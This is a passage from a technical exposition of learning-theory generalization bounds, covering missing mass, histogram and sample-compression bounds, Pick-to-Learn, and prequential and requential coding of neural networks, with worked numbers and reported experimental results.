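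R(h) ≤ missing mass, if R̂(h) = 0

David McAllester, who also proved the PAC-Bayes theorem, and Ortiz prove in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (2003) that the missing mass stays close to its mean for every distribution. The probability that it exceeds its mean by ε or more is at most exp(−nε²). Hoeffding's inequality does not give this result, because the values can have very different probabilities and their occurrences are not independent. McAllester and Ortiz handle the dependence by showing that the occurrences are negatively associated. More draws of one value leave fewer for the others, which makes large deviations of the total less likely than under independence.

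For 1,000 equally likely values and δ = 0.05, the missing mass gives much better limits on the risk than the count of histograms.

| Training examples | Limit from the exact count of histograms | Mean missing mass | Limit from the missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | practically 0 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 examples, each value occurs about ten times, and few samples miss any of the 1,000 values. A network of any size or a lookup table that fits a sample of this size perfectly is almost certain to have a risk near zero.

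A developer can estimate the missing mass without knowing D. The Good–Turing estimator, which dates from the 1940s, is the share of examples whose value occurs exactly once in the sample. According to McAllester and Ortiz, language modellers have used it extensively to estimate the probability that the next word is new. If 2% of the words in a text occur only once, the next word has about a 2% chance of being new.

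### When every example is new

If all the examples in a sample are different, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 1, and no bound that ignores the learning algorithm can be useful. A lookup table is a symmetric algorithm with zero training error. If its default label happens to be wrong for every example it has not stored, its risk equals the missing mass. A bound that covers all symmetric algorithms must cover this one, so its correction must be at least as large as the missing mass, however good its constants or proof.

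Photograph datasets are usually of this kind. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If they are all different, Suzuki and Wang's theorem gives a correction of about 4.4, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the first term of Cohen and colleagues' computable bound is exactly 1, because 50,000 values each have an empirical probability of 1/50,000.

Networks nevertheless classify new CIFAR-10 images well, and repetition of training images in the test set contributes little to this. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched for test images that also appear in the training set. They used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each of the 10,000 test images, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found no exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, possibly because its creators had removed them. About 3% of the test images had near-duplicates in the training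 set, such as the same photograph with shifted colours.

Barz and Denzler then replaced these images with new ones and tested six architectures on both versions. The ResNet-110 network had classified all the near-duplicates correctly, so repetition did help where it occurred. But its error on the whole test set rose only from 5.26% to 5.77% with the new images, and error across the six architectures rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points. A classifier that relied on repetition alone would have misclassified about 90% of the new images.

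The networks must therefore have learned something that carries over to images they have never seen. A small artificial problem shows how the histogram bound misses this. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to a million, all equally likely, and the label is "spam" from some threshold upwards. The algorithm sees 1,000 examples and sets its threshold to the smallest spam value among them. About 99.9% of the inputs do not occur in the sample, so the missing mass is 0.999. Yet there are only 1,000,001 possible thresholds, and the finite-class bound for zero training error limits the risk to

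(ln 1,000,001 + ln 20) / 1,000 ≈ 1.7%

The histogram bound is vacuous for the same algorithm and sample. Under the multinomial prior, the histogram has a complexity term of about 7,900 nats, or 7.9 per example.

This difference arises in the first step of the derivation, which replaces the prior probability of the learned hypothesis, P(A(S)), with that of the training set, Π(S). P(A(S)) can be much larger, because a huge number of training sets lead to the same threshold. The average of ln(1/P(A(S))) is about 7.9 nats here, a thousandth of the histogram's complexity. A prior over training sets can therefore give a good bound if the developer accounts for the differences between training sets that the algorithm ignores. The histogram bound accounts for only one such difference, the order of the examples.

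### Random labels on distinct images

The experiment with random labels used CIFAR-10, so the entropy explanation has to apply in the range where the bound is vacuous. One of the networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a small Inception architecture with 1.6 million weights, fitted the training set perfectly with both true and random labels. Without regularization or data augmentation, its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, so the gaps between training and test accuracy were about 14 and 90 percentage points.

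Suzuki and Wang's correction is about 4.4 for the true labels and larger for the random ones. Both values allow any gap, so the theorem does not imply that one gap will be small and the other large. The bound is vacuous for any dataset in which examples hardly ever repeat, although Suzuki and Wang describe vacuous cases as rare.

A variant of the experiment casts doubt on the explanation. In the original calculation, every draw of an image receives a fresh random label, which raises the Rényi entropy by ln 10. If each possible image instead has one fixed random label, the entropy is the same as with the true labels, which also give each image exactly one label. But as long as no image occurs twice, the two random labeling procedures produce statistically identical training sets. The network would fit both equally well and do equally badly on new images, with an error of about 90%.

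The gap can thus be 90 points without any increase in entropy. Only the true labels are related to the content of the images, so that a network can infer the label of a new photograph of a dog from other photographs of dogs. The entropy of the labelled examples does not measure this relationship, because it depends only on how often each combination of image and label occurs. It would not change if all the images swapped places.

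The explanation is sound when examples repeat often. With 1,000 possible images and a million examples, if each image always has the same label, a network learns the correct label for practically every image it is later given. If the labels are fresh random draws, there are ten times as many possible examples, and the direct bound rises from 0.033 to 0.101. Here the entropy measures how large a sample must be to represent the distribution accurately. However, the experiment's most striking result would not occur, because each image would appear about 1,000 times with roughly 100 copies of each label, and no classifier could fit those random labels.

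### The worst case and the stated limits

Suzuki and Wang also prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that an amount of data corresponding to the entropy can be necessary. The worst case in their theorem is a uniform distribution. The earlier example of student ID numbers and birthdays is similar, because no algorithm can do better than guess for students missing from the sample.

This theorem describes the worst case over both labellings and input distributions. The threshold problem also has uniform inputs, with an entropy of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, but 1,000 examples are enough because the labels follow a simple rule that the algorithm uses. A lower limit for unstructured labels therefore does not imply that image classifiers or language models need as many examples as their data have effective values.

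The uniform case also doesn't determine which order of Rényi entropy matters, because the entropies of all orders are equal for a uniform distribution. They can differ greatly for the uneven distributions of real data. Under the power law 1/k², the entropy of order 1/2 is infinite, but the mean distance after a million examples is below 0.004.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the entropy is difficult to estimate and that their theorem does not explain double descent. A model-independent bound has the same value for every network trained on a given sample, so it cannot reproduce a test error that rises and falls with network size. For the same reason, it cannot explain why one architecture generalizes better than another, or why larger models often do better than smaller ones.

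Suzuki and Wang defend the theorem as describing one possible scenario for very large models, in which overfitting stops getting worse beyond a certain point because even a model with unlimited freedom can exploit only the differences between the sample and the true distribution. The direct bound confirms that this can happen. Suppose a model predicts each character from the previous three, using 26 letters and a space. There are 27⁴ = 531,441 possible examples. Given a billion independent examples and a loss in [0, 1], the gap is at most 0.023, even for a network with a trillion weights.

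There are about 4 · 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty characters, and many long strings in new text never occur in the training data. Large language models use contexts of thousands of tokens, so the scenario does not describe them unless one can treat different contexts as equivalent.

Grouping similar inputs extends the argument to new ones. McAllester and Ortiz study histogram rules, which divide the inputs into clusters fixed in advance and give each cluster its most frequent label in the sample. The loss then depends only on the cluster and the label. With 1,000 clusters and ten labels, there are 10,000 combinations, and for 50,000 examples the finite version of the direct bound gives a correction of 0.23, even if no two images are identical. The same correction applies to any classifier whose output depends only on an image's cluster, but its accuracy depends on whether the clusters group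 images that share a label. The data distribution alone does not provide such a grouping, so the developer has to choose suitable clusters or rely on the architecture and the learning algorithm, whose properties a model-independent bound does not use.

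## Describing a hypothesis by a few training examples

The histogram bound accounts for algorithms that ignore the order of their training examples. Many algorithms also ignore most of the examples. If a fixed procedure can rebuild the trained hypothesis from k of the n examples, a developer can describe the hypothesis by specifying those k examples. Learning theorists call this sample compression, and the prior it uses is over subsets of the training set instead of weights or whole training sets.

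A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position, so retraining on them alone produces the same boundary. In the terminology of *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024), the support vectors are the compression set, and the SVM algorithm is the reconstruction function.

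Other hypotheses need a short message in addition to the training examples. A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold. If the threshold is that feature's value in some training example, we can describe the stump by that example and a message specifying the feature and the direction of the comparison. For images with 784 pixels, there are 1,568 possible messages, so encoding the message under a uniform prior takes 7.4 nats.

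### The bound

Suppose we fix k positions in the sample, such as 3, 17 and 20, and a message σ before seeing the data. The reconstruction function turns the examples at these positions, together with σ, into a hypothesis h. Since h does not depend on the other n − k examples, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to its error on them, as we would for a hypothesis fixed in advance. A union bound then extends the result to every choice of positions and message.

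Let the prior give each size k a probability P(k), divided equally among the C(n,k) subsets of that size, and each message a probability P(σ). For a loss in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ, every subset and message satisfy

R(h) ≤ R̂_out(h) + √( (ln C(n,k) + ln(1/P(k)) + ln(1/P(σ)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − k)) )

where R̂_out(h) is the average loss on the n − k examples left out of the subset. Bazinet and colleagues set P(k) to 6/(π²(k + 1)²), which lets the developer choose k after training.

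For n = 50,000, k = 1,000, no message and δ = 0.05, ln C(n,k) is 4,898 nats. The other terms add 17 nats, and the correction is √(4,915/98,000), or 0.22. The formula does not contain the number of weights, so the correction is the same for a model of any size. Identifying each selected example takes 4.9 nats, or 7.1 bits, whereas a CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, because the description only has to indicate which examples in the sample were selected.

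The selected examples must be excluded from the empirical risk because they helped to build the hypothesis. Suppose the procedure stores the first 5,000 of 10,000 emails in a lookup table and labels everything else "not spam". If half of all mail is spam and no message recurs, the table's risk is 50%. Its error is about 50% on the 5,000 emails left out of the table, but only about 25% on all 10,000. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 10,000 would give an upper bound of about 26%, well below the true risk. Priors over weights don't need this precaution because the sample doesn't affect which hypothesis a weight vector represents.

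If the hypothesis makes no errors on the left-out examples, the sharper form applies:

R(h) ≤ (ln C(n,k) + ln(1/P(k)) + ln(1/P(σ)) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

In the example with 50,000 images, this limits the risk to 10%. It also gives a non-vacuous bound for the threshold problem with a million possible inputs and 1,000 examples, where the histogram bound was vacuous. The smallest spam value in the sample determines the threshold, so describing it takes 6.9 nats under a uniform prior over the 1,000 examples and the option "nothing is spam". The risk is at most 1.0%, compared with 1.7% from the finite-class bound. The 1.0% bound would still hold if the inputs were real numbers, for which there are infinitely many thresholds.

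Unlike the histogram bound, this bound can also differ between true and random labels when no image repeats, because the number of examples the description needs depends on the labels. A network that fits random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly has a risk of 90%. For the zero-error bound to hold, any description of this network without a message must contain at least about 15,500 of the 50,000 training images.

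### How many examples a class needs

Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, introduced the idea and called the selected subset the kernel. They proved that a class of hypotheses is learnable if it has a suitable compression scheme. The scheme must reproduce all the labels of every sample that some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly, using a kernel whose size does not grow with the sample.

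Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, studied how large the subset must be. In one example, the hypotheses are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. They save only the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost positive points, and the smallest rectangle around these four labels every point in the sample correctly. The VC dimension d of this class is also 4. Floyd and Warmuth found compression schemes of size d for what they call maximum classes, and asked whether every class has a scheme whose size is at most proportional to d.

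In 2016, Moran and Yehudayoff gave the first limit for general classes that depends only on d, and it is exponential in d. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reduced it to about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, plus a message of about d bits. A multi-agent AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found this result autonomously.

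The scheme stores one set of examples without labels and groups together the hypotheses that agree on all of them. A fixed rule picks one representative from each group. The scheme also stores a smaller set of examples with labels, which determines the weights of the representatives' votes. The theorem limits the size of the description, but not the time needed to find it. The proportional limit that Floyd and Warmuth asked about remains open, according to *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026).

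### A sharper bound for stable selections

An SVM also selects the same examples after some of the discarded ones are put back. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) calls such a selection preferent, while older work calls it stable.

This helps because of a symmetry between the examples. Suppose such an algorithm trains on n + 1 examples and fits them all. If the last example is not among the k selected, deleting it doesn't change the hypothesis, so the hypothesis learned from the other n classifies the last example correctly. The last example is no more likely to be selected than any other, so the average risk is at most about k/n.

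Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, developed bounds of this kind that hold with high probability. The bounds limit the probability that a new example would change the selection. If an SVM separates its sample perfectly, any new example it misclassifies would change the selection, so the same bounds apply to its risk.

A counting argument explains most of the gain. Call a subset of k examples bad if a new example would change the selection with probability above ε. If the algorithm selects a bad subset from all n examples, it also selects it from any m of them that include the subset, and each of the remaining n − m examples leaves it unchanged. This last event has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^(n−m). The algorithm selects only one subset from m examples, so the C(m,k) candidates share a total probability of at most 1. The probability of selecting a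 bad subset of size k from all n is therefore at most

[C(n,k) / C(m,k)] · (1 − ε)^(n−m)

for every m from k to n. At m = k, this is the ordinary union bound. For n = 50,000 and k = 1,000, choosing m = 25,000 reduces the logarithm of the fraction from 4,898 to 703 nats, and the limit on the risk falls from 10% to 2.8%. Paccagnan and Tirlea's proof combines all values of m, which gives 2.2%. They also show that preference alone cannot yield a better bound, by constructing a case whose failure probability comes arbitrarily close to δ.

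The table compares the bounds for 50,000 examples, no message and δ = 0.05.

| Examples selected | Correction, any error | Limit on risk, zero error | Limit on risk, zero error and preferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.015 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary network training has no small compression set. Every example contributes to the gradients, so deleting almost any of them changes the final weights. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, therefore build the subset into the training procedure. Pick-to-Learn (P2L) wraps a loop around any learning algorithm:

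1. Start with an initial network that does not depend on the sample, and an empty subset.
2. Find the example outside the subset on which the current network does worst.
3. Add it to the subset and train on the subset.
4. Repeat until the network classifies all the examples outside the subset correctly.

Running P2L on the final subset alone reproduces the same network, and the selection is preferent, so the sharper bound applies.

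Paccagnan and colleagues tested P2L on the two-class version of MNIST that Dziugaite and Roy used, with 1,000 training images at a time. They compared it with holding out a test set and with a PAC-Bayes method, all at 96.5% confidence. Each method could use some of the images for initial training, and the table gives the results for the split with the best bound.

| Method | Bound on the error | Test error | Running time |
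|---|---|---|---|
| P2L | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 minutes |
| Held-out test set | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 seconds |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 minutes |

The held-out test set gave the tightest guarantee, but P2L produced the most accurate network, about as accurate as one trained the ordinary way on all 1,000 images. On an artificial regression problem with 200 examples, P2L had a better bound (17% against 25%) and a lower error. So P2L's advantage is clearest when data are scarce and a test set would take up a large share of them.

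P2L's bound requires zero error on the left-out examples. Bazinet and colleagues' 2024 bounds also cover networks that still make errors and real-valued losses such as the cross-entropy. Their derivation replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the exponential moments used in PAC-Bayes proofs. This gives a kl form for losses in [0, 1] and a linear form for some unbounded losses.

In an experiment by Bazinet and colleagues on telling the digits 0 and 8 apart, P2L trained on only 92 of 10,597 images. The test error was 0.25%, compared with 0.22% after training on all the images, and the kl form gave a bound of 5.05% at 99% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues report 1.04% for P2L's own bound, but the published formula for that bound gives about 1.25% for 92 images.

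P2L was also used to fine-tune DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The model was first trained on 180,000 reviews, and P2L then selected about 1,100 examples from another 144,000. The error bound was 13.9% and the test error was 5.6%, compared with a test error of 4.2% for ordinary training.

The loss of accuracy was much greater for single regression trees. When Bazinet and colleagues stopped P2L at the smallest bound, the trees' typical error in predicting the strength of concrete was 26.4, compared with 6.2 after training on all the data. On the full ten-class MNIST problem, PAC-Bayes gave a bound of 1.9%, compared with 7.1% for P2L with the kl form. Bazinet and colleagues point out that P2L picks the examples with the largest losses without checking whether the reduction in error justifies a larger subset.

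### Posteriors over subsets and messages

A developer can also average over several descriptions. In PAC-Bayes versions of sample compression, which Laviolette and Marchand began to develop in 2005, the posterior is a distribution over subsets and messages. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) uses a single subset but a posterior Q over messages. The bound's term for the message becomes KL(Q‖P), so the message can consist of real numbers.

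Describing a hypothesis by a few training examples has been applied to hypernetworks, which are neural networks that output the weights of another network. An encoder reads the training set and outputs a few of its examples and a message, from which a decoder produces the weights. Both are trained beforehand on many related tasks, so the decoder is independent of the new sample and can serve as the reconstruction function. If the decoder receives 5 of 1,000 examples and a 32-bit message, the description is 52 nats long and the correction is about 0.17, regardless of how many weights the decoder produces.

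### Networks trained in the usual way

P2L and hypernetworks certify only the networks they produce. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) shows how to certify a network that has already trained on all the data, using a second network, the surrogate, with its own guarantee. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. Its risk is therefore at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability of disagreement, which the developer can estimate from new, unlabeled images.

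With surrogates from P2L, the bound at 99% confidence was 3.9% on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10, for networks with test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%. Surrogates trained on a random subset gave much tighter bounds, 1.8% and 17%. The choice of a random subset does not depend on the contents of the sample, so the bound has no ln C(n,k) term, and the left-out images act as an ordinary test set. The tighter bounds are therefore not evidence that a few well-chosen examples can describe the network.

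For CIFAR-10, the unlabelled set contained about 9,000 images. The same number of labelled images would have certified the original network directly, with a bound of about 7.4%, so the surrogate method is mainly useful when new labels are hard to obtain.

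## Describing a model by the data that trained it

Sample compression works if a small part of the training data is enough to rebuild the model. A large language model learns a little from each of billions of tokens, so no small subset is enough to rebuild it. But anyone who has the training program, the initial weights and the full sequence of training batches can repeat the run and get the same model. An encoding of the batches is therefore also an encoding of the model, and its length depends on how well the batches can be compressed, not on the number of weights.

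### Prequential coding

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", compresses the training data with the model that is learning from it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace the principle to work by Dawid and Rissanen in the 1970s and 1980s. It is the transmission scheme behind the earlier estimate of how much information the Pythia models absorb. Both sides start from the same untrained model P₀. The sender encodes each batch X_t with the current model P_t, which takes about log₂(1/P_t(X_t)) bits, and both sides then train on it to obtain P_{t+1}. After T steps the receiver has the final model P_T, although the sender never transmitted a weight. The total cost is

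L = Σ log₂(1/P_t(X_t))

This sum uses each batch's loss just before the model trains on that batch, so L is the area under the training loss curve. In the terms of the histogram bound, prequential coding defines a prior over ordered training sets. The prior probability of a training set is the product of the probabilities that the successive models give to their next batches. A developer can compute this prior without knowing the data distribution.

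Suppose the batches are independent draws from a distribution P*. The average cost then splits into two parts:

E[L] = Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P*‖P_t)]

The first part is the entropy of the data. The second is the approximation error, which shrinks as the model's predictions improve. The entropy would remain in full even if the model were perfect, and it grows at the same rate with every batch, including batches from which the model learns nothing. Every prior over ordered sequences fails for the same reason.

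In the per-token bound for language models, the complexity C is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For a prequential code, C is the average loss during training. If that loss is 2 nats per token and the vocabulary has V = 50,257 tokens, the term C·ln V is about 21.7 nats. This is twice the loss of uniform guessing, and more data would not reduce it.

The code is much shorter when the model predicts only labels, because an image leaves little doubt about its label. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) encodes the 60,000 training labels of MNIST in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what a uniform code would need. The network it uses reached 99.5% test accuracy. The receiver must already have the training images, so the prior depends on the sample and the result does not give a bound of the usual kind.

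### Subtracting the cost of the data

To isolate the information in the model, the Pythia estimate took L and subtracted the code length of the same data under the final model. This is a common heuristic, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area between the loss curve and its final level.

Unlike the full sum L, the difference is not the length of a valid code, because no known procedure rebuilds the model from that many bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the subtraction would be correct, up to small terms, if both lengths were the shortest possible. But both are only upper limits on the shortest lengths, and the difference between two upper limits can be too small. For example, if the data contain a pattern that the final model misses, the second term is longer than necessary and the subtraction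 removes too much.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to justify the heuristic more rigorously for classifiers. They call the difference the prequential regret and prove that, on average, it is at least as large as the information that the trained weights contain about the labels, given the images. The proof requires the network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would, if that observer saw the images and the final weights and knew how likely each labelling was to produce those weights. This condition is demanding, because if every labelling leads to different weights, the observer knows the labels for certain, and no network with a training loss above zero meets the condition.

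In the experiments, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks, all badly underfitted, had a negative regret, although a code length cannot be negative.

Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on the test error from the regret, but these are vacuous whatever its value. They randomly split a pool of m + n examples into m for training and n for testing, and their prior has to encode the split as well as the weights. Suppose a fixed classifier is wrong on exactly n examples of the pool. The probability that the split puts all of these into the test set is 1/C(m+n, m). The bound rules out only events with a probability below δ/(2·C(m+n, m)), so it never excludes the possibility that the classifier is wrong on every test example. Their version for randomized training has the same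 problem. The evidence that the regret predicts generalization is therefore the correlation.

### Relative entropy coding

Most of a prequential code for text specifies which batches the model saw, but other batches from the same distribution would usually have trained an equally good model. A code could be shorter if it gave the receiver a random batch from the right distribution rather than one fixed in advance.

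Relative entropy coding aims to give a receiver a random draw from a target distribution Q. The sender knows Q and a reference distribution P, but the receiver knows only P.

For example, suppose P gives equal probability to 1,024 words, and Q gives equal probability to 512 of them and none to the rest. Sending a particular word with a code based on P takes 10 bits. Instead, both computers can use the same random seed to generate the same endless list of draws from P. The sender finds the first word on the list with nonzero probability under Q and transmits only its position. That word is an exact random draw from Q. Its position is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, so the codewords 0, 10, 110, … take 2 bits on average. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is 1 bit. If P covered a million words and Q covered half of them, the average would still be 2 bits, although sending a particular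 word with a code based on P would take 20.

This method is called rejection sampling. In general, the sender accepts a candidate y with probability

Q(y) / (R·P(y))

where R is the largest value of Q(y)/P(y) for any y. The sender examines R candidates on average, and the position costs about log₂ R bits plus a bit or two.

The weakness is that a single unusual value can determine R. Suppose that Q matches P except that it raises the probability of one word from one in a million to one in a thousand and lowers the others slightly to compensate. The divergence is then only 0.0085 bits, but R is 1,000 and the position costs about 11 bits. Hill, Alajaji and colleagues (2026), in *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding*, found a remedy that changes only how the sender encodes the position. It requires the receiver to know how likely each possible target Q was beforehand. Without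 that knowledge, one can use a different selection rule by Li and El Gamal, which scores the candidates and picks the one with the best score. Combined with a standard code for whole numbers, it needs on average at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2·log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits

If the draw is a whole batch of text with a divergence of 26,000 bits, the last two terms add only about 35.

The difficulty is computing time. According to *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (Theis and Yosri, 2021), the number of candidates needed for a good sample grows like 2 to the power of the divergence, and no general algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of bits sent.

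### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, combine the two ideas. They encode a model called the student, which trains entirely on text or images that it generates itself. A second model, the teacher, usually trains on real data and determines which of the student's samples it learns from. The student P_t and the teacher Q_t are both probability distributions over batches. Each step works as follows:

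1. A shared random seed and the current student P_t define a list of candidate batches.
2. The sender selects one of them by relative entropy coding, so that the selected batch X_t is a random draw from the teacher Q_t.
3. The sender transmits the position of X_t in the list.
4. The receiver regenerates X_t from P_t and the seed, and both sides train the student on it to obtain P_{t+1}.

The receiver never needs the teacher or any real data. Apart from the small overhead for each message, the expected length of the description is

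Σ KL(Q_t‖P_t)

If the teacher and the student make the same predictions, a batch takes only a few bits to encode, however unpredictable its text is. The number of weights does not appear in the sum either.

A good teacher has to be slightly ahead of the student. Suppose a student draws numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each training step moves the student's mean 10% of the way towards the teacher's. The divergence at each step is half the squared distance between the means. If the teacher's mean stays fixed at a distance of 1 from where the student's started, the divergences add up to 2.6 nats over all the steps. If the teacher's mean instead always stays 0.1 ahead of the student's, the total for moving the student the same distance is only 0.5 nats, but this takes 100 steps.

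Qiu and colleagues start the teacher and student from the same weights and then keep them close in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes random fluctuations that would otherwise lengthen the code. At intervals, they also replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train this copy on real data until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. They pause the student's training while the copy trains, so this step adds nothing to the code.

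This also explains why the subtraction heuristic often works as a rough guide. Finzi and colleagues (2026) show that it approximates the requential code length when the teacher stays fixed and closely matches the data distribution. A teacher that changes gives a shorter code. In their measurements, the heuristic's estimate was typically several times larger than the requential code length, but it ranked datasets in a similar order.

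A bound requires only that the code exists, so nobody has to transmit a model with it. The sender could not do so in practice, because a batch of half a million tokens at 0.05 bits per token has a divergence of about 26,000 bits, and the search would need around 2^26,000 candidates. Splitting the batch into blocks with 10 bits of divergence each would reduce this to about 1,000 candidates per block, but the overhead would raise the limit on each block's code length to 22 bits. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training data as the code would, and add up the divergences.

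Even this requires running the teacher and the student side by side, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Quantization, by contrast, works on any finished model. Optimizing a model directly for learnable structure would also require a signal for each batch that takes little computation, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither prequential nor requential coding naturally gives one.

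The guarantee also applies only to the student. A developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way can use it as a teacher and certify a student that imitates it, but the original model still has no certificate.

### The student as a prior over data

At each step, the student's distribution acts as a prior for the next batch and the teacher's as a posterior. The following derivation makes this precise using only the PAC-Bayes theorem and two properties of KL divergence, whereas Qiu and colleagues' argument relies on the length of a code.

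Let Π be the distribution of the batch sequence X = (X₀, …, X_{T−1}) when the student trains without a teacher, drawing X₀ from P₀, training on it, drawing X₁ from P₁, and so on. Π depends on the initial weights and the training program but not on the real training sample, so Π is a valid prior. Let Ψ be the distribution of the sequence when each X_t comes from the teacher Q_t instead. Ψ depends on the real sample because the teachers do.

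In both cases, the same batches produce the same student. The two probabilities of a sequence therefore differ only in one factor for each step:

ln(Ψ(X)/Π(X)) = Σ ln(Q_t(X_t)/P_t(X_t))

Averaging over sequences from Ψ gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(Ψ‖Π) = Σ E[KL(Q_t‖P_t)]

Now let P and Q be the distributions of the final student that result from Π and Ψ. The final student is a function of the sequence, so by the data-processing inequality

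KL(Q‖P) ≤ Σ E[KL(Q_t‖P_t)]

The left-hand side is the ordinary complexity term of the PAC-Bayes theorem, with a prior over trained students. Comparing two models' predictions on the batches is enough, so there is no need to write down this prior or compute any density over weights.

Under the prior, the training data are samples from the student's own distribution. The gradient of the log-likelihood on these samples is zero on average, so training moves the weights only at random. Data from the teacher give the updates a consistent direction, and the divergence measures how far the teacher's distribution must differ from the student's to do this.

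The theorem bounds the average risk over repeated runs with different random batches. The version of the theorem for a single draw from the posterior applies to the student from a single run, with the batch sequence as the hypothesis. This version replaces the KL divergence with the log ratio ln(Ψ(X)/Π(X)) for the actual batches. Qiu and colleagues estimate each divergence from the batch on which the student trains, so the sum they compute equals this log ratio, up to the conversion from nats to bits.

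Their own method involves a further source of randomness, because the coding bound applies to the messages' actual length, while the sum of the divergences limits their expected length. They prove that the difference between the actual and expected lengths is small in long runs. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that it stays below 1% of the total with 99% probability.

The description is wasteful when Π and Ψ disagree about which sequence led to a given student, and the difference between the two sides of the inequality measures this disagreement. If the student learns something early in training and later forgets it, the sum still includes the code length for that information, although the final weights no longer contain it. Qiu and colleagues call this an open problem, since their code can only grow as training continues.

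The histogram bound puts its prior on the real training set, and its penalty counts every difference between samples that changes the histogram. Here the prior is on synthetic batches, and the real sample adds to the penalty only to the extent that it makes the teacher differ from the student.

### Measured code lengths

Qiu and colleagues first compared compression methods on language-model architectures with about 100 million weights. They trained the models on 2 billion tokens from each of three sources: OpenWebText, which is web text, split into characters; small grey images from CIFAR-5M, with one token per pixel; and FineWeb, also web text, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

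The requential code was between one and two orders of magnitude shorter per token than the prequential code. On all three sources, the final requential code took less than 4 bits per weight, with the widest margins on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed file of 32-bit weights, so it did not compress the model.

They then varied the size of the model, from 1.7 to 247 million weights on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M and from 14 million to a billion on FineWeb. For each size, they recorded the code's length when the student reached the smallest model's final loss. Larger students needed shorter codes because they learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss in fewer steps and the teacher has less to correct. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight would have become about a hundred times longer over the same range.

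The same happened with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four or eight models, each with 77 million weights, on the same synthetic batches from a single teacher, so one sequence of messages is enough to rebuild all the members. Ensembles with more members needed a shorter code to match the final loss of a single model, even though eight members have 615 million weights in total.

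Part of this advantage arises because a larger model or ensemble uses more computation to encode and decode its own training data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large model could encode a small model's training data, which might shorten the small model's code too. The experiments therefore do not prove that small models are inherently more complex at the same loss.

The length of the code also measures how much there is to learn in a dataset. With one pass through 5 billion tokens from each source, random strings and repeated strings both gave short codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. The prequential code was about equally long for random strings, images and text, because it encodes randomness as well as structure.

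### From 4 bits to 1 bit per weight

For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues report a code of around 1 bit per weight. They insert it into the 2025 bound of Finzi and colleagues, which had used 4-bit quantization. With 4 bits, the complexity was 0.139 nats per token. With 1 bit, it is

C = 1 · 0.693 / 20 = 0.035 nats per token

and the largest term in the bound, C·ln V, falls from 1.5 to 0.38 nats. The other terms depend on √C, so they fall only by half. The table uses the value τ = 0.39 from the earlier fit for a billion weights and leaves out any loss from rounding.

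| Bits per weight | C | C·ln V | √(2C) | τ·√C | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

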